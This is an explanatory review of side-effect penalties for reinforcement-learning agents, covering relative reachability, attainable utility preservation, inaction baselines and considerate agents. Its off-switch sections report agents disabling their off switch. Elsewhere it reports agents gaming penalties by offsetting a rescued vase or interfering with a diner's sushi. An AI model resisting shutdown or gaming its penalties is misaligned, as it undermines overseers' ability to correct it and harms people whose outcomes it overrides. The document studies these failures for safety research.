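In the Box world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent can take a short route that leaves the box in a corner permanently, or a longer route that pushes it to the right. On the longer route, the agent can push the box back later, but it ends up on the other side of the box. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, so d is 1 for both. When Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent with the unreachability penalty, it took the short route with every baseline they used.

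### Counting the states that are lost

To distinguish small losses from large ones, Krakovna and colleagues introduced *relative reachability*. It considers every state the environment could be in, not only the baseline, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. States that are harder to reach from the agent's present state s than from the baseline s′ increase the penalty, but states that are easier to reach don't reduce it.

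Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, which has four possible states. The agent can reach all four from the untouched room, since it can break either vase, both or neither. Once it has broken the left vase, it can reach only the present state and the one where both are broken. It can no longer reach half the states, so d is 0.5 without discounting.

The same reasoning works for a room with n vases, where the state records only whether each vase is whole, so there are 2ⁿ possible states. After the agent breaks k vases, it can reach only the states in which those k are broken, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the total. Relative reachability is therefore 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

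| Vases broken | Relative reachability | Added by the latest vase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The measure ranks damage correctly, since breaking another vase always adds to the penalty. But it saturates, because each vase adds half as much as the one before. In a kitchen with 20 breakable objects, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one egg and just under 1 for a fire that destroys everything, so the fire now counts as worse than the egg, but only about twice as bad.

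A more detailed state description can make saturation worse. Suppose each egg can be in any of nine places or broken, and the agent can move whole eggs around. Breaking one egg makes nine-tenths of the arrangements unreachable, so the penalty is 0.9 for the first egg and only 0.09 for the second.

Relative reachability worked well in the Box world, where the agent with this penalty took the longer route with every baseline. Pushing the box into the corner rules out far more states than pushing it to the right, because a box in the corner can't be moved out again.

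### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures an agent's lost ability to pursue goals instead of its lost access to states. In the paper's setting, designers write a reward, watch what the agent does and then correct the reward. If a factory robot has already broken expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the corrected reward, even before anyone has written it.

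Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, R₂ and so on. For each, the agent learns the Q-value Qᵢ(s, a), which is how much of that reward it could collect if it took action a and then did its best. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing for one step (∅):

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then receives

r(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

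where λ does the same job as β, and the division keeps the result from depending on the size of the auxiliary rewards.

Suppose an agent that does nothing could go on to collect 10, 8 and 2 under three auxiliary rewards. Breaking a vase reduces the 8 to 3 and leaves the others unchanged. The total change is 5, which is divided by the original total of 20 and multiplied by λ, so the agent loses 0.25λ. It would lose the same amount for picking up a master key that raises the 2 to 7.

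Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for gains as well as losses in what it can attain, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. An agent that has been switched off can't collect any reward, so disabling the switch increases what it can attain under almost every reward function. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage this. In a small test world, the agent with the full penalty left the switch alone, while a version penalised only for losses disabled it. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also discourage desirable changes.

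Attainable utility includes something close to relative reachability as a special case. If each auxiliary reward gives 1 for reaching one particular state, the agent's ability to collect that reward measures how easily it can reach the state.

#### Why random goals can work

Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary rewards by giving every state a random number between 0 and 1, instead of choosing rewards that people would recognise as worthwhile. Agents still avoided side effects. The default was 30 random rewards, but five were enough in the Box world. They suggest this works because the ability to pursue one goal tends to go with the ability to pursue others. Broken equipment, for example, makes it harder to produce anything. If goals were unrelated, an agent would need an enormous number of random rewards before it happened to protect the right thing.

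Random goals can rank losses quite differently from relative reachability. Ten vases have 1,024 possible arrangements, each with its own random reward. A patient agent can collect roughly the best reward among the arrangements it can still reach, and the best of N random numbers between 0 and 1 averages N/(N + 1). Breaking the first vase lowers N from 1,024 to 512, which reduces the average best reward by about 0.001. Breaking the tenth lowers N from 2 to 1 and reduces it by about 0.17. Random goals therefore protect the last vase most and relative reachability protects the first most, so neither matches the preferences of an owner who likes all ten equally.

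Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved a result that connects attainable utility with reversibility. Suppose an agent can certainly travel between two states, in either direction, within k steps. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the best total it can collect under any reward differs between the two states by at most

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

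With γ = 0.97, the most discounted reward an agent could collect is about 33. If it can move between two states in one step, the most it can collect from each differs by at most 1. If moving between them takes up to 17 steps, the difference can be as large as 13.5. An agent that moves a crate therefore loses little reward if it can easily put the crate back, but this limit doesn't apply if it can't.

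### Tasks that might come next

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues derived a measure from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it. They add a bonus to the task reward for being able to carry out future tasks:

bonus(s) = β × D × Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach a particular goal state. F(i) is the probability that this task comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is the discounted reachability of its goal state from s. D is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − γ before that, as if the current task had a small chance of ending at each step.

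In the basic version, every state is equally likely to be the next goal, so the sum is the average reachability of all states.

A reward for reversibility is a special case of this bonus. Suppose the only possible future task is to return to the starting state s₀. Then F is 1 for that task and 0 for all others, and the sum reduces to R(s; s₀), the reachability of the start. Rewarding R(s; s₀) gives the agent the same incentives as subtracting 1 − R(s; s₀), because the two differ only by a constant. Once the agent has broken an egg, this task is impossible and the agent loses the whole bonus. With many possible future tasks, it would still have some bonus left to protect.

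Because returning to the start is also one of the tasks in the basic version, Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the bonus discourages every side effect that a reward for reversibility would. But in an environment with 1,000 states, that task counts for only a thousandth of the average.

The choice of future tasks determines how much damage reduces the bonus. If each task is a goal state that specifies the condition of every object, each broken vase rules out half the remaining goals, so each further breakage reduces the bonus by less, as with relative reachability. If each task instead involved a single vase, such as putting flowers in it, breaking one of n vases would rule out only one task in n, and each breakage would reduce the bonus by the same amount. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of tasks from human feedback, which would give the agent some information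 about what people want.

The basic version also gives the agent a reason to stop other people from using things up. An agent trying to keep every future task possible would take food away from someone about to eat it.

### Results in the Box and Soko-coin worlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared these rewards in small grid worlds. In the Vase world, the agent could walk around a vase to reach its goal. The comparison also included the Box world and two versions of Soko-coin, a modified Sokoban with two or three boxes and an equal number of coins. In Soko-coin, the agent had to collect all the coins, which disappeared when it took them, so the task required irreversible steps. The agent could reach the coins faster by pushing boxes where it couldn't retrieve them, and each such box counted as a side effect.

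The table gives the average number of side effects per episode at the end of training.

| Addition to the task reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned approximation | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for reversibility prevented the side effect only in the Vase world, where the agent could finish its task without any irreversible step. In the other worlds it made no difference. After taking one coin, the agent could no longer return to the starting state, so pushing boxes against walls didn't reduce its reward any further.

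Calculating the future-task bonus exactly removed every side effect, but it needed too much memory for three boxes. Krakovna and colleagues approximated the bonus by training a small neural network to estimate how quickly the agent could get from one state to another. With three boxes, the agent using this approximation still spoiled about a third of them. In the Vase world, the approximation did worse than the simple reward for reversibility, so a better measure can lose its advantage if the agent estimates it poorly.

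### Larger worlds

Exact relative reachability requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other, so 1,000 states give a million pairs. Researchers soon began testing less demanding methods in a larger environment called SafeLife. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced this environment, which is based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent moves around the grid, creating or removing patterns for points. Green patterns near its path earn nothing, but many fall apart if the agent disturbs them.

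Wainwright and Eckersley scored side effects by comparing the green cells with where they would have been without the agent. They kept this score out of training because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells and nothing else. They also warned that reachability measures are particularly hard to use in levels with random growth, because the agent almost never sees the same state twice.

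Turner and colleagues adapted attainable utility in 2020 to SafeLife, whose levels have billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grid worlds. They used one auxiliary reward instead of many random ones. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. This number served as the auxiliary reward, though nobody chose what it should represent. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could collect, and then trained on its real task with the penalty.

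The table compares its results with those of PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | higher than PPO | 28% of PPO's |
| Create patterns, more green cells | lower than PPO | 63% of PPO's |
| Create patterns amid random growth | 111% of PPO's | 39% of PPO's |
| Remove patterns | about the same | about 75% of PPO's |

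These reductions are useful, although much of the damage remained. Turner and colleagues also tested a cruder method that penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state. In environments without random growth, this method prevented at least as many side effects as attainable utility did, but the agent earned less reward. In environments with random growth, the agent usually earned no reward.

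The SafeLife results also weaken the original explanation for why random goals work. The agent did worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards than with one, although adding more had helped in the small worlds. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who could not fully explain it. They also tested agents mainly on the levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase as they used more levels.

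### Where β comes from

All these methods need a number, called β or λ, that sets how heavily lost options count against the task reward. The agent causes side effects if this number is too low and does nothing if it is too high. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues found that their agent stopped moving when they raised λ far enough. In the earlier grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could collect no auxiliary reward. Reaching the goal therefore brought a penalty of λ and a reward of 1, so the agent never went there if λ was above 1.

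In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best on a score the agent never saw. The score represented the designers' true preferences about both the task and its side effects. This is a fair way to find out what a penalty can do at its best, but it assumes that somebody can already say which outcomes are good. A designer who could do that everywhere could train the agent on the score instead. Krakovna and colleagues also tuned β separately for every penalty in every world, so the results don't show that a value chosen in one world would work in another.

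In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest β that still let the agent earn the full task reward, or at least 90 per cent of it with the learned approximation. This method needs no score for side effects, but it assumes that completing the task is worth whatever damage the task requires. If a robot could make an omelette only by burning down the kitchen, the designer would keep lowering β until the robot burned it down, even though most people would rather go without the omelette.

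This method can also fail when there is a careful way to do the task. Suppose a kitchen has 20 breakable objects, including the eggs, and the robot's reward is reduced once, at the end, by β times its relative reachability. Before that penalty, making an omelette carefully earns 1, a quicker, careless method that sets the kitchen on fire earns 1.1, and doing nothing earns 0.

If the omelette takes three eggs, careful cooking is worth 1 − 0.875β and careless cooking is worth about 1.1 − β. The robot cooks carefully if β is between 0.8 and 1.14, so setting β to the largest value at which the robot still makes an omelette works well.

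With four eggs, careful cooking is worth 1 − 0.9375β. It beats careless cooking only if β is above 1.6, and beats doing nothing only if β is below 1.07, so no value of β makes the robot cook carefully. The robot makes the omelette carelessly and burns the kitchen if β is below 1.1, and does nothing if β is above 1.1.

This failure comes from saturation, because the four necessary eggs use up nearly all of the penalty. A penalty that rises by a fixed amount c for each broken object, like the potential that effectively counted vases for Rahaman and colleagues, would leave much more room to penalize the fire. The penalty would be 4c for four eggs and 20c for the fire, so any c between about 0.006 and 0.25 would lead to careful cooking. But the penalty would still be the same for every object, whether an egg or an heirloom.

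Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that any early mistakes are overly cautious ones. A related post, *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*, reports experimental support for this approach of gradually increasing how much impact the agent may have.

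Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the range of useful λ values can be very small. A designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may skip that range, going from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe. The designer must also recognise when the agent's behaviour has become useful but is not yet harmful, which again requires judging side effects.

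In some cases no value of λ works because d measures the wrong thing. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction might produce a small amount of toxic waste and another a larger amount of harmless oxygen. With a high λ, the system shuts the plant down, while with a lower one it can choose the toxic reaction because that releases less. The system needs to know which kind of waste people mind, and it can't learn this from a change in λ.

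*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents a more recent method that adjusts λ while the agent works. It raises λ after each harmful outcome and lowers it slightly after each harmless one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near a target the user sets. Someone has to decide which outcomes count as harmful and how many are acceptable, so the user supplies values directly. The guarantee covers only the average over many actions, so it would not rule out an early kitchen fire, and λ would rise only after the fire.

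## Changes made by others, and options that belong to others

In most of the test worlds described so far, nothing changes unless the agent changes it. But in kitchens and on streets, other people change things too, and some changes happen by themselves. A penalty that compares the present with the past also counts changes the agent didn't cause, so the agent can lower its penalty by preventing them.

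In a 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world representing a sushi restaurant. A dish of sushi sits on a conveyor belt, which moves one square each time the agent acts. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry diner eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt.

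The agent took the sushi off the belt when the penalty was relative reachability and the baseline was the starting state. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, the agent can't restore it, so every state with a whole dish becomes unreachable. Removing the dish first keeps those states reachable and lowers the penalty. This is *interference*, in which an agent avoids a penalty by preventing changes that it would not have caused.

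The simpler unreachability penalty did not lead to interference. It measures only how hard it is to return to the exact starting state, and in this restaurant that is impossible whatever the agent does. The penalty stays at its maximum of 1, so the agent gains nothing by taking the dish. In the Box world, the penalty was also insensitive to what the agent did, which allowed the agent to push a box into a corner.

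### A formal test for interference

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues defined an interference incentive precisely. The definition uses a *baseline policy*, π′, which is a default way of acting, such as doing nothing. It also sets the task reward to zero, so the agent receives only the auxiliary reward, r_aux, which is meant to prevent side effects. From the starting state s₀, a policy π is then worth

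W_π(s₀) = E[r_aux(s₀) + γ r_aux(s₁) + γ² r_aux(s₂) + …]

There is an interference incentive if some policy π_int does better than the baseline policy:

W_π_int(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

In other words, an agent with no task could earn more by stepping in than by letting things take their course.

Their simplest example has only two states, which could stand for a whole dish and an eaten one. If the agent does nothing, a diner eats the dish and it stays eaten, but the agent can hold on to the dish to keep it whole. Suppose the auxiliary reward is the average reachability of the two states, as in the basic bonus for future tasks. While the dish is whole, the agent is already in one state and can reach the other in one step, so with γ = 0.99 the average is (1 + 0.99) / 2, or 0.995. After the dish is eaten, the average falls to (0 + 1) / 2, or 0.5, so the agent gets more reward by holding on to the dish.

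To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the start. The first agent gets credit for a future task only if the second could do it too. If they would need N and N′ steps to complete the task, the credit is the average of

γ^max(N, N′)

so it depends on whichever agent is slower. In the example, the second agent did nothing and the diner ate the sushi, so neither agent gets credit for a task that needs a whole dish. Holding on to the dish is now worth (0 + 0.99) / 2, or 0.495, while letting the diner eat is worth 0.5.

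Krakovna and colleagues prove that this filter removes every interference incentive when each action has one certain outcome. In that case, the credit for a task can never exceed what the second agent could get, and an agent that follows the baseline policy gets exactly that much. They left environments with uncertain outcomes to future work.

In the sushi world, an agent that calculated the bonus exactly interfered once per episode without the filter and never with it. With the learned approximation, the filter reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05. The filter did not change the number of side effects in the Vase, Box and Soko-coin worlds, where nothing changes by itself.

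### Comparing with a world in which the agent did nothing

The second agent in this method provides an *inaction baseline*, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The diner eats the sushi in that baseline too, so the agent receives no penalty when the diner eats it in the real restaurant.

The inaction baseline causes a different problem when the task is to prevent something. In another world from the 2019 experiments, a vase will break if it reaches the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so saving it creates a difference that the agent can keep being penalized for until the 20-step episode ends. Some agents took the vase off the belt, collected the points, and then put the vase back on to break. Undoing the intended result of a task to return to the baseline is called *offsetting*.

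Whether an agent offset its rescue of the vase depended on how Krakovna and colleagues measured the difference. If reachability is discounted, saving the vase counts as a small loss, because states with a broken vase are now a few steps further away. Without discounting, saving it incurs no penalty, because the agent can still reach all those states. But if gains in reachability are also penalized, offsetting returns even without discounting, because more states are reachable with a whole vase than with a broken one.

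### Comparing with a world in which the agent skipped its last action

Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent offsetting. At each step, the agent compares the result of its latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing for that step. It is therefore penalized only once for taking the vase off the belt, when it collects the reward. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back doesn't reduce the agent's penalty.

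Comparing outcomes only one step after an action can miss delayed damage. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the vase being on the belt. The agent therefore needs to simulate two futures, one in which it takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues added up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones.

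Even these simulations can leave an agent with no reason to clean up after itself. In Krakovna and colleagues' example from 2020, an agent must open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. In the simulation, the agent does nothing after opening the door and the vase breaks, so the real agent is penalized as soon as it opens the door. From then on, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so the agent would get no credit for closing the door and goes straight to the shop.

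With the inaction baseline, the agent would compare the house with one where nobody had opened the door, and would have a reason to close it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the inaction baseline in 2020, although the stepwise baseline had done better in their earlier experiments.

### Offsetting that people want

Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes something it did earlier. Lindner and colleagues distinguish it from putting the vase back on the belt by the purpose of the task. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, whereas it took the vase off the belt to save it. They conclude that no existing baseline prevents the harmful kind of offsetting while allowing the useful kind.

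One possible solution is to use the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe, so that putting the vase back would lose it reward. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore other damage. Some tasks have no clear end. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after its work is done has a reason to avoid being switched off.

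They suggest using a causal model instead. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal, but could undo its other effects. This would work for the door and the vase, but only if the task has a definite goal. A causal model also can't show which consequences of the goal people wanted. If the rescued vase ends up blocking a doorway, both its survival and the blocked doorway follow from the rescue, and the agent would need to know that people want only the first.

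### When doing nothing means a crash

The inaction and stepwise baselines both require someone to specify what doing nothing means. For a cleaning robot, standing still is usually harmless. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. With the stepwise baseline, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

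A better default would be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues note that this is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues point out that the inaction baseline can also fail here, because if the agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, doing nothing from the start ends in a crash. They suggest that experts could design a safe default for each kind of work, though this takes time and isn't always possible. Those experts would supply some of the knowledge of acceptable behaviour that a general penalty was supposed to replace.

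### Results for each baseline

The table shows what agents did in the 2019 experiments with relative reachability, when they paid only for losses.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt, with discounting | Vase on the belt, without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | took the dish | kept the vase safe | kept the vase safe |
| Inaction | left the dish | put the vase back | kept the vase safe |
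| Stepwise inaction | left the dish | kept the vase safe | kept the vase safe |

Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, on a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 is interference or offsetting. The agents that scored 0 did so because of a penalty meant to make them careful.

Turner and colleagues found a similar pattern with attainable utility. Their agent with a starting-state baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and their agent with an inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems. Neither group included a case like the open door in these tests, so the results make the stepwise baseline look better than it is.

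### The off switch

Another change that an agent might prevent is people switching it off. Turner and colleagues tested this in a world where the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless it disables an off switch within the first two steps. The best result is for the agent to leave the switch alone, even though that means failing at its task.

Krakovna and colleagues ran the same test with different baselines. With the inaction baseline and a penalty only on losses, agents disabled the off switch, whether the penalty measured relative reachability or attainable utility. Staying on doesn't reduce the agent's options, so the agent isn't penalized for disabling the switch. Agents that were also penalized for gains left the switch alone, as Turner and colleagues had found.

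The results depended on details of the test. With a starting-state baseline, all of Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible, but Turner and colleagues' agent with the same baseline disabled it unless the penalty was very heavy. In another test world, where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of reaching the end of the episode, penalising only losses did not lead agents to disable the switch.

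Even a penalty on gains can fail if the agent looks only one step ahead. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. If the agent disables the off switch on the first step, it can collect 250 points in total. If it waits until the second step to disable the switch, it can still collect 249. The measured gain from disabling the switch is therefore only 1 point, even though the agent would be shut down if it never disabled it. Turner and colleagues solved this by simulating several steps of inaction, so the comparison included the shutdown.

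A penalty on gains in the agent's own abilities protects the off switch only indirectly, because the formula doesn't represent the people who might want to turn the agent off. If they lost the use of the switch in a way that left the agent's abilities unchanged, the penalty would be zero.

### Counting other people's options

An action can be easy for the agent to undo and still deprive someone else of something. A tall robot that puts a vase on a high shelf can take it down at any time, so the action's degree of reversibility is 1, but the vase's owner may be unable to reach the shelf.

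Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed rewarding an agent for the state in which it leaves the world for others. In their basic setting the agent finishes its task before anyone else acts. It doesn't know exactly who will come next or what they will want, but it has a list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives

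α₁ × task reward + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

The weights α₁ and α₂ are called *caring coefficients*. If α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else. The future-task bonus without a baseline is a special case of this formula, with no discounting and only the agent's own value functions.

In one experiment, two agents in a workshop each had to build a box. They shared one key to the factory, and each step carried a 1-point penalty. When they worked at the same time and α₁ was set to 1, the results depended on α₂.

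| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it returns the key if it gives the second agent's points more than one-ninetieth of the weight it gives its own. If it gives them more weight than its own, it will give up 8 points so that the second agent can gain 8, which doesn't improve their combined total.

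*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) retells a separate experiment in which the shortest path to an exit crosses the garden of a neighbour, Alice. She loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers. When the agent gives her losses a weight of 1, it walks around the garden. At a weight of 10, it also gives up 50 points to build a fence, because it counts the 20 points she would lose if Bob walked through as 200. Bob then has to take the longer path. Under the earlier definition, the fence would count as interference because it prevents a change that Bob would have made, but Alice would probably be glad of it.

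#### What the agent has to know about other people

Alamdari and colleagues assume that the agent has the list of value functions and their probabilities. They suggest that the list might come from observation, simulation or surveys, but acknowledge that they offer no way to obtain a realistic one. Different people's points may also be on different scales, in which case the caring coefficients can't be compared directly. In their 2024 example, a robot cooking in a shared student kitchen has to leave some milk for others and keep allergens away from allergic students. It can't learn about those allergies from how easily it could restore the kitchen.

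Another version in the 2021 paper needs less information. The agent estimates which tasks others might attempt and checks whether they could still start those tasks, instead of estimating how much they value each state. In a test with a shared mail room, the agent had to leave the key somewhere after collecting a package. With a weight of 1, it chose the nearest place, which two of the five other agents could enter. With a weight of 5, it chose a room open to four of them, and with a weight of 25, a distant common area open to all five. The agent needed to know which rooms the others could enter and that they might want their mail, but not how much they wanted it.

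### Helping people without knowing their goals

Some researchers have tried to protect other people's options without estimating what those people want. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes a helper trained to increase the number or variety of states that another agent, the leader, could reach within a set number of steps. In one grid, the leader's goal was an apple behind a door that only the helper could open. When the helper looked far enough ahead, it learned to stand on the switch that kept the door open, though it had been given no information about the apple.

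In a second grid, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead sometimes blocked the entrance, because the leader would have fewer places to go once inside. The diner with the sushi is in a similar position, because eating it rules out every other use of it. People often use up options to get what they want, and a helper that only counts options may try to stop them. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoided the problem by making the helper look further ahead, but they could tell which setting worked only because they knew where the apple was.

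These methods still need information about how people act. In their larger experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the helper's reward directly from the leader's policy. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an algorithm that increases a person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much their actions affect what happens next. This algorithm also takes the person's policy as an input.

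Increasing one person's empowerment can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a user, an assistant and a bystander in 400 randomly generated grids with movable boxes. The assistant reduced the bystander's control in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on its abilities and training. The highest figure came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time.

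Yang and colleagues measured these losses against an assistant that acted at random, and this baseline affects what counts as a loss. In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that blocked the way. This counted as a loss of control because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. Measured against an assistant that did nothing, the same behaviour would have caused no loss.

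Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the empowerment of both the user and the bystander, weighted equally. In 106 of 110 grids, an assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's control. The new assistant increased it in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less. They note that there is no objectively correct way to weight the two people, and that with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

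Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that relative reachability and attainable utility measure the agent's options instead of people's. They propose measuring a person's power by the goals that person could achieve:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the discounted probability that the person would achieve goal g if they pursued it, and the sum covers every goal on a list of possible goals. The suggested value of the exponent ζ is 2, which favours reliable options. Someone certain to achieve whichever of two goals they choose has a power of 1. Someone with a half chance at each of four goals has a power of 0, because four times 0.5² is 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

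The agent needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would act if they had each one, including the mistakes they would make. It doesn't need to know anyone's actual goal. Heitzig and Potham think the list could come from large language models, which contain statistical information about what people in general want. The formula gives every goal on the list equal weight, so many trivial goals could outweigh a few important ones.

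Heitzig and Potham combine many people's power into one number, using a formula whose value increases when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. They defend this choice as fair, so the designers are openly making a value judgement, even though the agent never learns what any individual wants. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave tests of the method to a companion paper.

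## Which differences count when a state is restored

To check whether an agent can get back to an earlier state, someone has to decide what counts as the same state, and the right answer can depend on what people care about. This matters because the argument for avoiding irreversible actions relies on the check apparently not needing a list of goals that people might have. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power does need such a list.

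### The bucket and the pool

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, imagines a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket at the edge holds water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool. The fastest way across is to run, kicking the bucket into the pool. Whether the robot can undo the kick depends on what has to be the same as before.

| What has to be the same | Can the robot restore it? |
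|---|---|
| The rough amount of water | Yes, by dipping the bucket in the pool |
| The balance of salts | Only with a lot of difficult work |
| The molecules | No |

Armstrong imagines three buckets. One holds ordinary water, another holds water carefully balanced for an industrial process, and the third holds water from the last bath a beloved husband took before he died. Refilling the bucket from a pool would adequately replace the ordinary water but not the other two. A robot with good enough instruments could detect every physical difference between the buckets, but it could not determine from those measurements which differences matter.

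Armstrong rejects having the robot leave every bucket alone. Almost any action does great and permanent harm by some possible standard, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do nothing. People will also sometimes want it to kick the bucket. He concludes that a measure of irreversibility must include some human preferences, because only they determine whether kicking the bucket is forbidden, allowed or required.

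### Finer and coarser descriptions

The example illustrates a general point. A state description can be written as a rule f that gives each detailed physical state x a label f(x). Two states count as the same if they have the same label. The degree of reversibility then depends on f:

φ_f(s, a) = sup_π P(the agent reaches a state x with f(x) = f(s), if it takes a and then follows π)

A description g is coarser than f if it ignores some of the differences that f records and adds no new ones. Any way back under f is then also a way back under g, so

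φ_g(s, a) ≥ φ_f(s, a)

A coarser description of states can make an irreversible action reversible, but not the other way around. If the description records the time and the position of every particle, the agent can't undo anything, and if it gives every state the same label, every action counts as reversible. Any useful description lies somewhere in between, and choosing one means deciding which differences to ignore.

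Relative reachability averages over all the states in the description, so it doesn't follow the same rule. Suppose a vase is either whole or broken. Breaking it makes one of the two states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Now suppose the description also records which of nine places the pieces are in, and the robot can carry them from one place to another. Breaking the vase now makes only one state in ten unreachable, so by adding detail about the pieces, the designer has lowered the penalty to 0.1.

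A program could learn a description instead of getting one from a designer. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) analyses a method that represents states according to which policies reach them. A policy's share for a state is how often it reaches that state, divided by the total for all policies. Under a technical assumption, two states have similar representations exactly when these shares are similar. This helps an agent reuse a skill, because a policy that reaches one state will probably reach another with a similar representation.

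However, the representation can leave out damage. Suppose a robot puts cups on a shelf, and one cup in ten chips whichever policy it follows. Knowing whether a cup is chipped then doesn't help identify the policy, so the method would treat chipped and whole cups as the same. The representation reflects what the robot can control, which may not include everything people care about.

### Irreversibility in thermodynamics

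In physics, too, whether a change is irreversible depends on how the state is described. Wallace (2023), in *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, compares two people, Alice and Bob, who want to extract energy from two boxes of chlorine gas, one containing only the isotope chlorine-35 and the other only chlorine-37. Then the partition between the boxes disappears and the gases mix. Alice has no equipment that can distinguish the isotopes, so nothing relevant has changed for her. Bob has membranes that let only one isotope through, and he could have used them to extract energy. For him, the mixing is irreversible and has wasted that energy.

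Wallace describes the difference with a *coarse-graining*, a mathematical operation that removes fine details from the description of a system. A finer coarse-graining also represents finer control. Someone with complete control over the particles could reverse the mixing, so at the finest level everything is reversible. But for the robot at the pool, a finer description makes restoration harder, because it adds things to restore without giving the robot any new abilities.

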